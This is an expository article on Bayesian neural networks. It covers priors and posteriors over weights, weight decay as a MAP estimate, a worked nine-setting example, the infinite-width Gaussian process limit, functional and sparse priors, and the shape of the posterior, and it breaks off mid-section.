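# Bayesian neural networks: probability distributions over weights and the predictions they give

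## Neural networks as probability models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) instead of a single value for each. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits a set of examples, and every later prediction uses that setting. The Bayesian approach starts with a distribution over all possible settings, chosen before seeing the examples (the prior), and uses the examples to update it (the posterior). It then predicts by averaging the predictions of all the settings, with each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

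Bayesian neural networks use a distribution over weights because many weight settings usually fit the same examples about equally well but disagree about new inputs. Keeping only one trained network hides this disagreement. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) contrasts models that output only an answer, such as a class label, with models that output a probability distribution. It gives medicine as the most obvious place where the difference matters, because a physician needs to know how certain a prediction is before deciding whether to trust it.

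### From outputs to probabilities

A network with weights w gives the output f_w(x) for input x, where w is a list of all the weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes a layered design in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes the sum through a fixed curve, such as tanh, which is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. Training adjusts w in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the examples.

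Nothing in this is a probability yet. An output of 0.96 is just a number, and it gives no hint of how surprising an observation of 0.5 would be. For that, the modeller has to add an assumption about how observations scatter around the output. Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, makes the usual one: the observed y equals f_w(x) plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ. The network now defines a probability density for every possible y:

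p(y | x, w) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) · exp( −(y − f_w(x))² / 2σ² )

Suppose the data D consist of n input-output pairs and the noise in each is independent of the rest. The density of all the observed outputs together is then the product of n such terms. This product, as a function of w, is the likelihood, p(D | w). Taking its logarithm and flipping the sign turns the product into a sum:

−log p(D | w) = Σ (y_i − f_w(x_i))² / 2σ² + constant

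The constant does not depend on w, so the weights with the smallest squared error also have the highest likelihood. Training a network on squared error therefore amounts to assuming Gaussian noise with the same σ at every input. The value of σ does not change which weights are best, but it has a large effect on the probabilities. A miss of 1 adds 2 to the sum above when σ = 0.5 and 50 when σ = 0.1. Because σ is often unknown, Neal gives it a vague prior and integrates it out.

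Classification needs a different step. A network that sorts images into three classes has three outputs, and as Denker and leCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, point out, raw outputs of this kind break the rules of probability, which require positive numbers that sum to one. The common remedy is the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the total:

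p(y = c | x, w) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Softmax turns outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. So the standard loss for classification is also a negative log-likelihood. But softmax only ensures that the numbers are positive and sum to 1, so one still has to check whether answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

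### Bayes' rule for the weights

The likelihood gives the probability of the data for given weights, but learning has to infer the weights from the data, which requires probabilities for the weights themselves. These probabilities are degrees of belief. A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident someone is, on the information they have, that a statement is true, and it can apply to a one-off matter such as rain tomorrow or the value of a particular weight. A frequency cannot, because it is the share of a long run of repeated trials in which an event happens. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, works with degrees of belief and cites a 1946 result by Richard Cox that they obey the ordinary rules of probability if they meet some simple consistency requirements. It is harder to say how far this result justifies interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief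 in a real network.

With a prior p(w) in hand, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The numerator multiplies how well a weight setting explains the data by how plausible it was beforehand. The denominator, p(D), is the same product summed (or integrated) over all settings. It is the marginal likelihood, and here its only job is to make the posterior probabilities add up to one. The prediction for a new input is then an average over the posterior:

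p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

The predictive distribution averages the predictions of every network that the architecture allows. Settings of the weights that explain the data badly have little effect on this average.

The most common prior is an independent Gaussian on each weight, centred on zero with some standard deviation s. Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, justify this choice by observing that the weights of ordinarily trained networks tend to be small and lie around zero, but concede that a meaningful prior is hard to specify when the network is a black box. This is a fairly weak basis for a prior belief, since it reflects where ordinary training tends to end up and includes no knowledge of the problem at hand.

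### Weight decay as a MAP estimate

Take minus the logarithm of the posterior, with Gaussian noise and the Gaussian prior, and drop the constants:

−log p(w | D) = Σ (y_i − f_w(x_i))² / 2σ² + Σ w_j² / 2s² + constant

Multiplying through by 2σ² leaves the squared error plus λ Σ w_j², with λ = σ²/s². This penalty is weight decay, which practitioners knew long before they interpreted it as a prior. It is a standard guard against overfitting (fitting the noise in the examples along with the pattern) and works by pulling every weight towards zero. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, interpret such penalty terms as a form of prior probability. The minimum of the penalised loss is therefore the peak of the posterior, the most probable weight setting, called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. A training run that stops early or settles in a local minimum has not found the MAP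 estimate, and Bishop warns that a network's posterior typically has many local peaks.

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp derive the same formula from message length, without mentioning belief. A sender must transmit the correct outputs to a receiver who has only the inputs, and does so by sending the weights and the network's errors in the shortest total message. If both parties use fixed Gaussian distributions to code the errors and weights, the message length is the penalised loss above, up to a constant. Hinton and van Camp note that only the ratio of the two variances matters, and that choosing it by testing on held-out data usually works better than guessing.

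The MAP estimate leaves out how uncertain the weights are, as a network with one weight shows. Let f(x) = wx, with σ = 0.5 and s = 1, so that λ = 0.25, and suppose we have a single observation, y = 0.8 at x = 1. The best weight is 0.8 without the penalty and 0.64 with it, where (0.8 − w)² + 0.25w² is smallest. Ordinary training gives only the value 0.64, but the posterior is a Gaussian around it with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a weight of 0.2 or 1.1 is still quite credible after one noisy observation. At x = 10, those two weights predict 2 and 11.

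The conventional and Bayesian approaches therefore use the same prior and loss. The Bayesian approach keeps the whole posterior distribution over the weights and uses it to make predictions. Bishop describes the conventional method as the approximation one gets by assuming that the posterior is a sharp spike at its peak. That assumption may be harmless with a great many examples per weight, but clearly not with a single example.

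### An example with nine weight settings

The integrals cannot be computed exactly for almost any real network, but a small enough network allows exact sums. For example, if each of the two weights in f(x) = w2 tanh(w1 x) can be −1, 0 or 1, there are nine possible settings, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/9.

The nine weight settings give only three different functions. In five of them at least one weight is 0, so the output is 0 everywhere. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), flipping the signs of both weights leaves the function unchanged, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give tanh(x), while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give −tanh(x). A prior that gives every weight setting equal probability therefore puts 5/9 on the flat function and 2/9 on each of the curves, even if no preference among the functions was intended.

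We now observe y = 0.8 at x = 1, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5. Since tanh(1) is 0.762, the rising curve misses this value by 0.038, the flat function by 0.8 and the falling curve by 1.562. The table gives the likelihood factor exp(−miss²/0.5) for each; the factor 1/√(2πσ²) is the same for all three and cancels.

| Function | Settings | Prior | Likelihood factor | Prior × factor | Posterior | Output at x = 2 |
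|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 2 | 0.222 | 0.997 | 0.2216 | 0.587 | 0.964 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.1545 | 0.409 | 0 |
| −tanh(x) | 2 | 0.222 | 0.008 | 0.0017 | 0.004 | −0.964 |

Each entry in the posterior column is the entry before it divided by that column's sum, 0.378. One data point has nearly eliminated the falling curve. It has also made the rising curve more probable than the flat function, but only slightly, because the flat function started with a high prior probability.

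Before the observation, the average prediction at x = 2 was 0 because the two curves cancelled. Afterwards it is 0.587 × 0.964 + 0.409 × 0 − 0.004 × 0.964, or about 0.56. The MAP estimate is a tie between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which each have a posterior probability of 0.293 and predict 0.964. Reporting only that prediction leaves out the 41 per cent chance that the function is flat.

The predictive distribution must be computed by averaging the networks' outputs. Averaging their weights and running the resulting network once fails badly here. Each setting of the weights has a mirror image with both signs reversed and equal posterior probability, so the averaged weights are (0, 0), and the network with those weights predicts 0 at every input.

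The example also shows that the MAP estimate of the weights may not give the most probable function. If the observation is changed to y = 0.6, the most probable single settings are still (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with probability 0.217 each, while each of the five flat settings has probability 0.111. But the five flat settings all give the same function, which has a total probability of 0.556, compared with 0.433 for the rising curve. Wolpert's *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* makes this point against the usual Bayesian justification of network training, and shows that a search for the most probable function needs a correction term in the loss.

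The average over weight settings can be computed by exact summation only for very small networks. A network with 100 weights that each take one of three values already has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ settings, and real weights vary continuously and can number in the billions. Nearly all practical work on Bayesian neural networks therefore aims to approximate this average reasonably well.

### Scores for probabilistic predictions

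Researchers compare methods by scoring their predictions on data kept out of training. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the class with the highest predicted probability is the correct one. Accuracy doesn't depend on how high that probability is, so a correct answer at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

The log-likelihood of a test case is the logarithm of the probability (for a continuous output, the density) that the predictive distribution gave to the actual outcome, and the score is the average over test cases. Higher is better, although many papers report the negative, in which case lower is better. In the nine-setting example, if the outcome at x = 2 is 1, the MAP prediction scores −0.23 and the averaged prediction scores −0.67, which is worse because it is less confident. If the outcome is 0, the MAP prediction scores −2.08 and the averaged one −0.92.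 Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A probability of 0.01 on the correct class scores −4.6, while a probability of 0.9 scores −0.1. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot improve the expected score by stating any others.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which the events occur. Valdenegro-Toro interprets a classifier's probability for its answer as the probability that the answer is correct, and calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from the actual share of correct answers. The usual version sorts the test cases into bins by the probability of the chosen class, then averages the gap between the mean probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by the number of cases. Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers with probability 0.9 and gets 48 right (0.8), and gives 40 answers with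 probability 0.6 and gets 26 right (0.65). Its accuracy is 74 per cent, and its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A low calibration error alone doesn't show that a classifier is useful. If two classes are equally common, a program that ignores its input and always gives a probability of 0.5 has a calibration error near zero.

### Origins

Most of these ideas date from a few years around 1990. Goan and Fookes trace the first Bayesian neural network to a 1989 paper by Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla, which put a prior on the weights and derived a posterior but offered no practical way to compute the marginal likelihood. In their follow-up, *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), the three required that minimising the error be equivalent to maximising a likelihood, and derived from this a probability distribution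 over all networks with the same architecture. In 1991 Buntine and Weigend added approximate methods for computing error bars, pruning weights and comparing networks, most of which added little computation. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, turned the approach into a working procedure that also chose the strength of the weight decay. These practical methods approximated the posterior by a Gaussian. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, instead drew samples from the posterior, which can bring the prediction as close to the exact one as computing time allows. On a simulated robot arm with 200 training cases, Neal found that the averaged output of 250 sampled networks had a slightly lower test error than any conventionally trained network in the comparison, after about four hours of computing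 per run. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp gave every weight its own mean and variance and trained both, an early form of what is now called mean-field variational inference. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, argued that Bayesian methods make complex networks usable on limited data without overfitting, and examined what a prior over weights implies about the functions a network computes.

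## From a prior over weights to a prior over functions

A prior over the weights of a network is also a prior over functions, because every weight setting makes the network compute one particular function. To draw a function from this induced prior, one draws a weight vector w from p(w) and computes f_w(x) at the inputs of interest. The probability of any set A of functions (those that rise everywhere between 0 and 1, say) is the total prior probability of the weight settings that compute a member of A:

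P(f ∈ A) = ∫ 1[f_w ∈ A] · p(w) dw

Here 1[·] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The architecture matters as much as p(w), because it determines which function each w produces. With the same Gaussian prior on the weights, tanh units give smooth curves, while ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, give curves made of straight pieces.

A prior over weights affects predictions only through the prior over functions it induces. The likelihood of a weight setting w depends only on the outputs f_w(x), so two different weight priors that induce the same distribution over functions lead to the same predictive distribution.

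A prior that looks neutral on the weights need not be neutral on functions, as the uniform prior over nine weight settings showed. The problem is harder to see in larger networks, because nobody can tell by inspecting p(w) how much of the weight space computes functions of a given kind. The integral above rarely has a closed form. Neal's 1996 book describes an important exception, a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer.

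### The infinite-width limit

Take a network with H hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j h_j(x), with j running from 1 to H

Here h_j(x) is the output of hidden unit j after its activation function (a fixed curve such as tanh or ReLU). Suppose the output bias b has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ_b², and each output weight v_j has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance ω²/H. Suppose also that each hidden unit's incoming weights are drawn from the same distribution, independently of the other units' weights.

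The prior mean of f(x) is then 0 at every input. For the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′, multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average over the prior. Every term containing two different output weights, or the bias and an output weight, averages to zero. The remaining terms are

E[f(x) f(x′)] = σ_b² + Σ_j (ω²/H) · E[h_j(x) h_j(x′)] = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x) h(x′)]

All H units have the same expectation, so H cancels and the covariance is the same at every width.

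Width does affect the shape of the distribution. Apart from the bias, f(x) is a sum of H independent, identically distributed terms, each with variance proportional to 1/H. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian as H grows, provided that E[h(x)²] is finite. By the multivariate version of the theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process, and the function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is its kernel. So in the limit, a single covariance formula can replace the complicated distribution over many weights.

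ReLU units make a convenient example. Suppose that a hidden unit's weighted sum, before the activation function, is a standard normal variable at each of two inputs, with correlation ρ between them. Then

E[h(x) h(x′)] = ( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) ) / 2π

This equals 0.5 for ρ = 1, 0.304 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.159 for ρ = 0. With ω² = 1 and no bias, the output has variance 0.5 at any input, and the outputs at two inputs with ρ = 0.5 have correlation 0.61.

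With Gaussian noise, the posterior also has an exact formula. If we observe y = 1 at x with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the predicted mean at x′ (again with ρ = 0.5) rises from 0 to 0.304 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.41, and the standard deviation of f(x′) falls from 0.71 to 0.61. The calculation averages over infinitely many weights without sampling or training any of them. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (Alberts and Bilionis, 2026) notes that the computation for basic Gaussian process operations grows with the cube of the number of data points.

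### Why the output weights must shrink with width

The factor 1/H in the prior variance keeps the output variance from growing with the number of hidden units, H. Without it, each output weight would have a variance of 1. In a network with 1,000 ReLU units whose weighted sums are standard normal, each unit would then contribute 1 × 0.5 to the output variance, for a total of 500, or a standard deviation of about 22. With the factor, each weight has a variance of 1/1,000, and the output variance is 0.5.

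In regression, where practitioners usually rescale the observed outputs to a standard deviation of 1, an output standard deviation of 22 means that almost every function drawn from the prior has values that are far too large. In a two-class network with two such outputs, the difference between the outputs has a standard deviation of about 32. Softmax gives one class a probability above 0.99 whenever the size of this difference exceeds 4.6, which happens in about 88 per cent of prior draws at any given input. A standard normal prior on each weight, though it seems uninformative, therefore strongly favours extremely confident classifiers. With the 1/H scaling, the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and fewer than one draw in 100,000 is that confident at a given input.

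### Deep networks

In 2018 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, and separately Alexander Matthews and colleagues, extended the Gaussian process limit to networks with several hidden layers. When the first hidden layer is very wide, the weighted sums going into the second layer are themselves draws from a Gaussian process, and one can repeat the argument layer by layer. If k_l is the kernel of the weighted sums at layer l and φ is the activation function, then

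k_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[φ(z) φ(z′)]

where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with the variances and covariance that k_l gives for x and x′. Later proofs cover convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks.

We can use the recursion to calculate how depth affects the prior. Suppose a network has ReLU layers with ω² = 2 and no biases, which keeps the variance constant from layer to layer, and two inputs have uncorrelated weighted sums in the first layer. The network's outputs at these inputs have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two, 0.68 with four and 0.83 with eight. A deep enough network drawn from this prior gives nearly the same output for both inputs.

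In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) plotted functions sampled from tanh networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers and standard normal priors. Their networks divide each layer's sum by the square root of the width. This 1/H scaling of the variance keeps the outputs at a sensible size, but the sampled functions still tended towards horizontal lines as the depth increased.

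### What finite width changes

A finite network with Gaussian weights has the covariance derived above, but its outputs are not exactly Gaussian. If we fix the hidden units, f(x) is Gaussian with variance σ_b² + (ω²/H) Σ_j h_j(x)². This variance changes with each draw of the hidden units, so f(x) is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails (more probability on extreme values) than a single Gaussian with the average variance. Kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. In the ReLU example without a bias, it is 3 + 15/H, which is 4.5 with ten hidden units and 3.015 with a thousand, so the correction is small for a single wide layer.

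Under independent Gaussian priors on the weights, units in deeper layers follow sub-Weibull distributions, a family that allows much heavier tails than the Gaussian, according to a 2019 result by Mariia Vladimirova and colleagues (cited in Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026, *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*).

The loss of learned features is probably the more important difference. In the infinite limit, each output weight shrinks to zero, so no single hidden unit affects the output. The prior and architecture fix the kernel, which determines which inputs count as similar, and training data cannot change it. A finite network can adapt its hidden units to the task, for example by turning some into edge detectors for images, and much of the success of deep learning comes from this. In a finite network with several outputs, the outputs also share hidden units, so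 data about one can help predict another. Under Neal's prior, this benefit disappears because the outputs become independent as the width goes to infinity.

A different choice of prior can keep the features. Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, use one that Sell and Sumeetpal Singh proposed in 2023, in which the weight from unit j of one layer to unit i of the next has variance σ²/(ij)^α, with α greater than 1. These variances add up to a finite total without division by H. With α = 2, the first of the weights going into an output has more than 60 per cent of their total variance, however many units the layer contains. The first few units can therefore keep substantial weights in an infinitely wide network and act as features. The modeller has to assume, however, that a few hidden units carry most of the information.

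### Checking the prior of an image classifier

One can examine an induced prior without any theory by drawing weights from their prior, running the untrained network on real inputs and looking at the outputs. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) ran one on a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with shortcut connections between layers. They gave every weight a standard normal prior and used as inputs the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

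For each draw of the weights, they averaged the predicted class probabilities over all the images. A single draw typically put most of the probability on the same few classes for every image, whether it showed a frog or a lorry. These classes changed from draw to draw, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform. This means that the prior is nearly neutral between the classes for any one image. Across images, however, it gives a high probability to classifiers that hardly distinguish one photograph from another, a belief that probably nobody holds.

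Part of this result is probably because deep networks tend to give similar outputs to unrelated inputs, although the shortcuts and normalisation layers of a ResNet complicate the calculation. Wenzel and colleagues got similar results when they scaled the variances with the size of each layer, so the missing 1/H factor does not fully explain the result.

A poor prior can still lead to good predictions if the data are strong enough to override it. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.1 to 0.9 on all 50,000 images multiplies the likelihood by 9^50,000, or about 10^47,700. Functions that classify well can therefore start with a tiny prior probability and still dominate the posterior. But a ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights. If good classification required each weight to lie in a particular range containing a tenth of its prior probability, the prior probability of a good set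 of weights would be 10^-270,000, too small for that gain in likelihood to overcome. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much the prior matters.

On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the family of the weight prior seems to matter little. The table compares three priors for the same network, a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional layers with a recurrent layer that processes the text in order. Each row averages the predictions of 80 weight settings from a single run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that is exact in the long run.

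| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1/40 | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, variances 1/40 and 1/160 | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic, variance 1/40 | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The logistic distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian and does slightly better on all three scores. With the usual 25,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.002, so the differences are barely larger than chance would produce.

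The central limit theorem gives a reason to expect this. In a wide layer, the shape of the prior on each weight mostly averages out, leaving only the effect of its variance. The Gaussian and logistic priors have the same variance, so they give nearly the same prior over functions. Comparing them therefore doesn't test whether a substantially different prior over functions would do better. Changing the variance of the Gaussian is a more demanding test. On both IMDB and CIFAR-10, a wide range of variances worked well, and only very small ones clearly hurt performance.

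### Heavy tails and correlated weights

A wide network has a substantially different prior over functions only if its weight prior breaks one of the assumptions behind the limit. One option is a prior with infinite variance, such as the Cauchy distribution, under which a few very large weights dominate the sum however many units there are. Another is a prior that makes the weights depend on one another.

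In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for suitable priors by examining the distribution of weights in ordinary trained networks. They trained the networks without a weight penalty, because a penalty acts as a prior and would have distorted the pattern. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters (here 3 × 3 grids of weights) across the image, neighbouring weights in a filter tended to have similar values.

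A prior can include both patterns. Fortuin and colleagues used Laplace and Student-t distributions for the tails. For the filters, they used a Gaussian in which the covariance between two weights falls with their distance d in the grid as exp(−d), so the correlation is 0.37 between adjacent weights and 0.06 between weights at opposite corners. They then sampled from the posterior under each prior and compared the predictions on standard image sets.

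The results depended on the architecture. In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors gave much lower test error and better log-likelihood than the Gaussian, but calibration improved on one image set and got worse on the other. In convolutional networks, the heavy-tailed priors did not help, even though the trained weights were also heavy-tailed. The correlated prior did better there than the independent Gaussian, but only slightly unless the experimenters also artificially sharpened the posterior. That practice raises separate questions about whether the prior is at fault. On a group of small regression problems, heavy-tailed priors helped little or not at all.

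The method also uses some of the data twice, since the trained weights that suggested the priors came from image sets later used as tests. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge a risk of overfitting, but reply that they took only the general shape of the distributions from the trained networks and did not fit the priors' parameters, which seems a reasonable defence. A more serious problem is that heavy-tailed priors failed in convolutional networks, because this means the distribution of trained weights is an unreliable guide to a good prior.

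### Starting from the functions

Instead of guessing at weights, the modeller can first decide what the functions should look like and then search for a weight prior that produces them. Tran and colleagues describe the desired functions by a Gaussian process, whose kernel has parameters with a plain meaning. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = α² exp(−|x − x′|² / l²)

Here α sets the typical size of the function and l sets how quickly it varies. With l = 1, function values at inputs 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.78, while those at inputs 2 apart have a correlation of only 0.02. Someone who knows that a quantity changes slowly over time can express this through l, but would not know how to express it through the variances of the weights.

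Tran and colleagues draw functions from the Gaussian process and from the network, then adjust the parameters of the weight prior to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of draws. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It can be estimated from samples alone, whereas the more common KL divergence would require the density of the network's functions, which nobody can compute. The fitting uses no observed outputs, so the result is still a prior, and standard samplers can then draw from the posterior.

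Tran and colleagues report large and systematic improvements over other priors in regression and classification, including with convolutional networks. They acknowledge that the choice of a Gaussian process as the target is "essentially heuristic", since no theory shows that such priors are better. The practical reason to make a network imitate a Gaussian process, rather than use one directly, is that a network can learn from small batches of data, while an exact Gaussian process requires too much computation on large data sets.

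Alberts and Bilionis skip the fitting and write the desired covariance directly into the density of the weights. Their method rests on Mercer's theorem, which splits a kernel into a sum of fixed functions φ_n (the eigenfunctions), each with a positive number λ_n (its eigenvalue) that gives the variance of the random function along φ_n. If c_n(w) is the component of the network's function f_w along φ_n, the Mercer prior is

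−log p(w) = ½ Σ_n c_n(w)² / λ_n + constant

This resembles weight decay, but it penalises features of the function rather than the size of the weights. The main test case is Brownian motion, the jagged path of a random walk in continuous time, for which φ_n is a sine wave and the λ_n fall quickly, from λ_1 = 0.405 to λ_10 = 0.0011. A component of 0.2 along the first wave therefore adds 0.05 to the penalty, while the same component along the tenth adds about 18, so functions drawn from the prior often contain slow waves but rarely large fast ones.

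The first 20 eigenfunctions account for 99 per cent of the variance of Brownian motion, but networks drawn with only 20 terms followed the broad trend and lacked the fine jaggedness. The distribution of the outputs needed about 1,000 terms to pass a statistical test against true Brownian motion, and it still failed close to the starting point. Widening the networks improved the match up to about 1,000 units, while adding layers made it worse.

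The formula also has a theoretical gap. It assigns a density to each weight setting according to the function that setting computes, but doesn't correct for how many settings compute the same function, which also affects the function's probability, as in the nine-setting example. Alberts and Bilionis leave a proof of convergence to future work.

In their most striking application, Alberts and Bilionis used 48 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide over four years to predict the next two. They gave the prior a rising trend and a yearly cycle, and the predictions continued the cycle, with uncertainty that grew further from the data. They compared this network with one that had independent Gaussian priors, but the two also differed in architecture. The Gaussian network had three hidden layers of 64 units, while the network with the Mercer prior had a single layer of 1,500 units and wave-shaped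 input features. They also give no scores. The example shows that the method can put real knowledge into a network, but not how much of the result is due to the prior.

### Priors that favour few connections

Sometimes the modeller's knowledge is that only a few inputs matter, without knowing which ones. The horseshoe prior expresses this by giving each weight its own random scale from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that most weights are close to zero and a few are large. Arnstad and colleagues add competition between the weights. In their Dirichlet scale mixture prior, the weight from input k to hidden unit j has the distribution

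w_jk ~ N(0, τ² λ_j² ξ_jk), with Σ_k ξ_jk = 1

The scale τ applies to the whole layer and λ_j to hidden unit j. The shares ξ_jk divide the unit's variance among its incoming weights. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random positive numbers that add up to 1. If one of ten inputs gets a share of 0.9 and the others split the rest equally, then with τ = λ_j = 1 the standard deviation is 0.95 for that input's weight and 0.11 for each of the others. A parameter of the Dirichlet distribution controls how uneven the shares tend to be.

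Arnstad and colleagues compared two versions of this prior against a Gaussian prior and a horseshoe prior in networks with 16 hidden units. The Friedman data are artificial and have ten inputs, five of which affect the output. The Abalone task is to predict the number of rings on a shellfish from its measurements. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Prior | Friedman, 100 examples | Friedman, 500 examples | Abalone, 10% of the data | Abalone, full data |
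|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.601 | 1.150 | 2.918 | 1.990 |
| Horseshoe | 2.079 | 1.113 | 2.578 | 1.949 |
| Dirichlet, half-Cauchy λ | 2.359 | 1.106 | 2.475 | 1.965 |
| Dirichlet, half-Student-t λ | 1.887 | 1.107 | 2.702 | 1.956 |

The Gaussian prior does worst in every column, by a wide margin when data are scarce and by little when they are plentiful. The evidence that the Dirichlet priors improve on the horseshoe is weaker, because the order of the other three priors changes from column to column. The Dirichlet priors have a clearer advantage in pruning. On Abalone, when Arnstad and colleagues pruned each sampled network separately, they could remove 80 to 90 per cent of the weights with the Dirichlet priors before the error rose, compared with 40 to 50 per cent with the Gaussian and horseshoe priors.

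The comparison somewhat favours the sparse priors because they included a guess that four inputs were relevant, which is close to the true number for the Friedman data. But a prior is supposed to supply correct information of this kind, and with 100 examples the sparse priors cut the error by up to 27 per cent.

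## The posterior over weights and its shape

The prior and the likelihood determine the posterior up to a constant factor. Minus the logarithm of their product is the energy, a name borrowed from physics:

U(w) = −Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w) − log p(w), with i running from 1 to n

The posterior is then

p(w | D) = exp(−U(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−U(w)) dw

A weight setting with low energy has high posterior density, and the MAP estimate has the lowest energy. Raising the energy by 1 divides the density by e, or about 2.7.

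### How data outweigh the prior

The energy has one term for each example but only one prior term, so the prior matters less as n grows. Suppose weight setting A has an average log-likelihood per example 0.01 higher than setting B, but B is 100 times more probable under the prior. The prior term is then lower for B by log 100, or about 4.6. With 100 examples, the sum of the data terms is lower for A by only 1, so B remains more probable. With 50,000 examples, the sum is lower for A by 500, a likelihood ratio of about 10^217, and the difference in the prior term is negligible.

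Suppose the earlier one-weight network f(x) = wx, with the same noise and prior, has n observations at x = 1 that average 0.8. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean 3.2n/(4n + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(4n + 1). One observation gives 0.64 ± 0.45, ten give 0.78 ± 0.16, and a hundred give 0.798 ± 0.050. As n grows, the prior's shift of the mean towards zero shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

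In a larger network, more data doesn't narrow the posterior of some weights. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, point to weights attached to inputs that are zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel that is always black. Such a weight is always multiplied by zero, so it drops out of all n data terms. If the priors are independent, its posterior equals its prior for any n.

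### Why nobody can compute the normalising integral

The constant Z is the marginal likelihood p(D). If the output is linear in the weights and the noise and prior are Gaussian, the energy is quadratic and Z has a simple formula. That formula doesn't apply even to f(x) = w1w2x, because squaring the error produces a term in w1²w2², and tanh or ReLU units make the energy more complicated still. Numerical integration on a grid is impractical for networks with many weights because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights.

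One could also draw weights from the prior and average their likelihoods. This average converges to the correct value as the number of draws grows, but almost all draws fit the data very poorly, and the average depends on the rare good settings that a feasible number of draws will miss.

Theorists can approximate Z in special cases. In *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2024) do this for deep networks with nearly linear units and fewer examples than input dimensions, using methods from physics without full proofs. They also find that the effect of n depends on the ratio of depth times n to width. When the width is much larger than both the depth and n, the posterior is that of a fixed kernel, as in the infinite-width limit, and the network learns features only as the ratio grows. A ten-layer network of width 100,000 with 1,000 examples has a ratio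 of 0.1.

Training and sampling need only U, because Z cancels when we compare the densities of two weight settings and does not affect the slope of the log posterior.

### Copies of the same solution

Knowing U at one point reveals little about the overall shape of the posterior. The posterior can have several peaks because the same function has many copies in weight space, or because different functions fit the data. It can also have flat directions, along which the weights can change without changing the function. People often call all of these "multimodality", although they affect predictions quite differently.

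Copies come from symmetries of the network. In a network with one hidden layer of tanh units,

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j tanh(u_j x + a_j)

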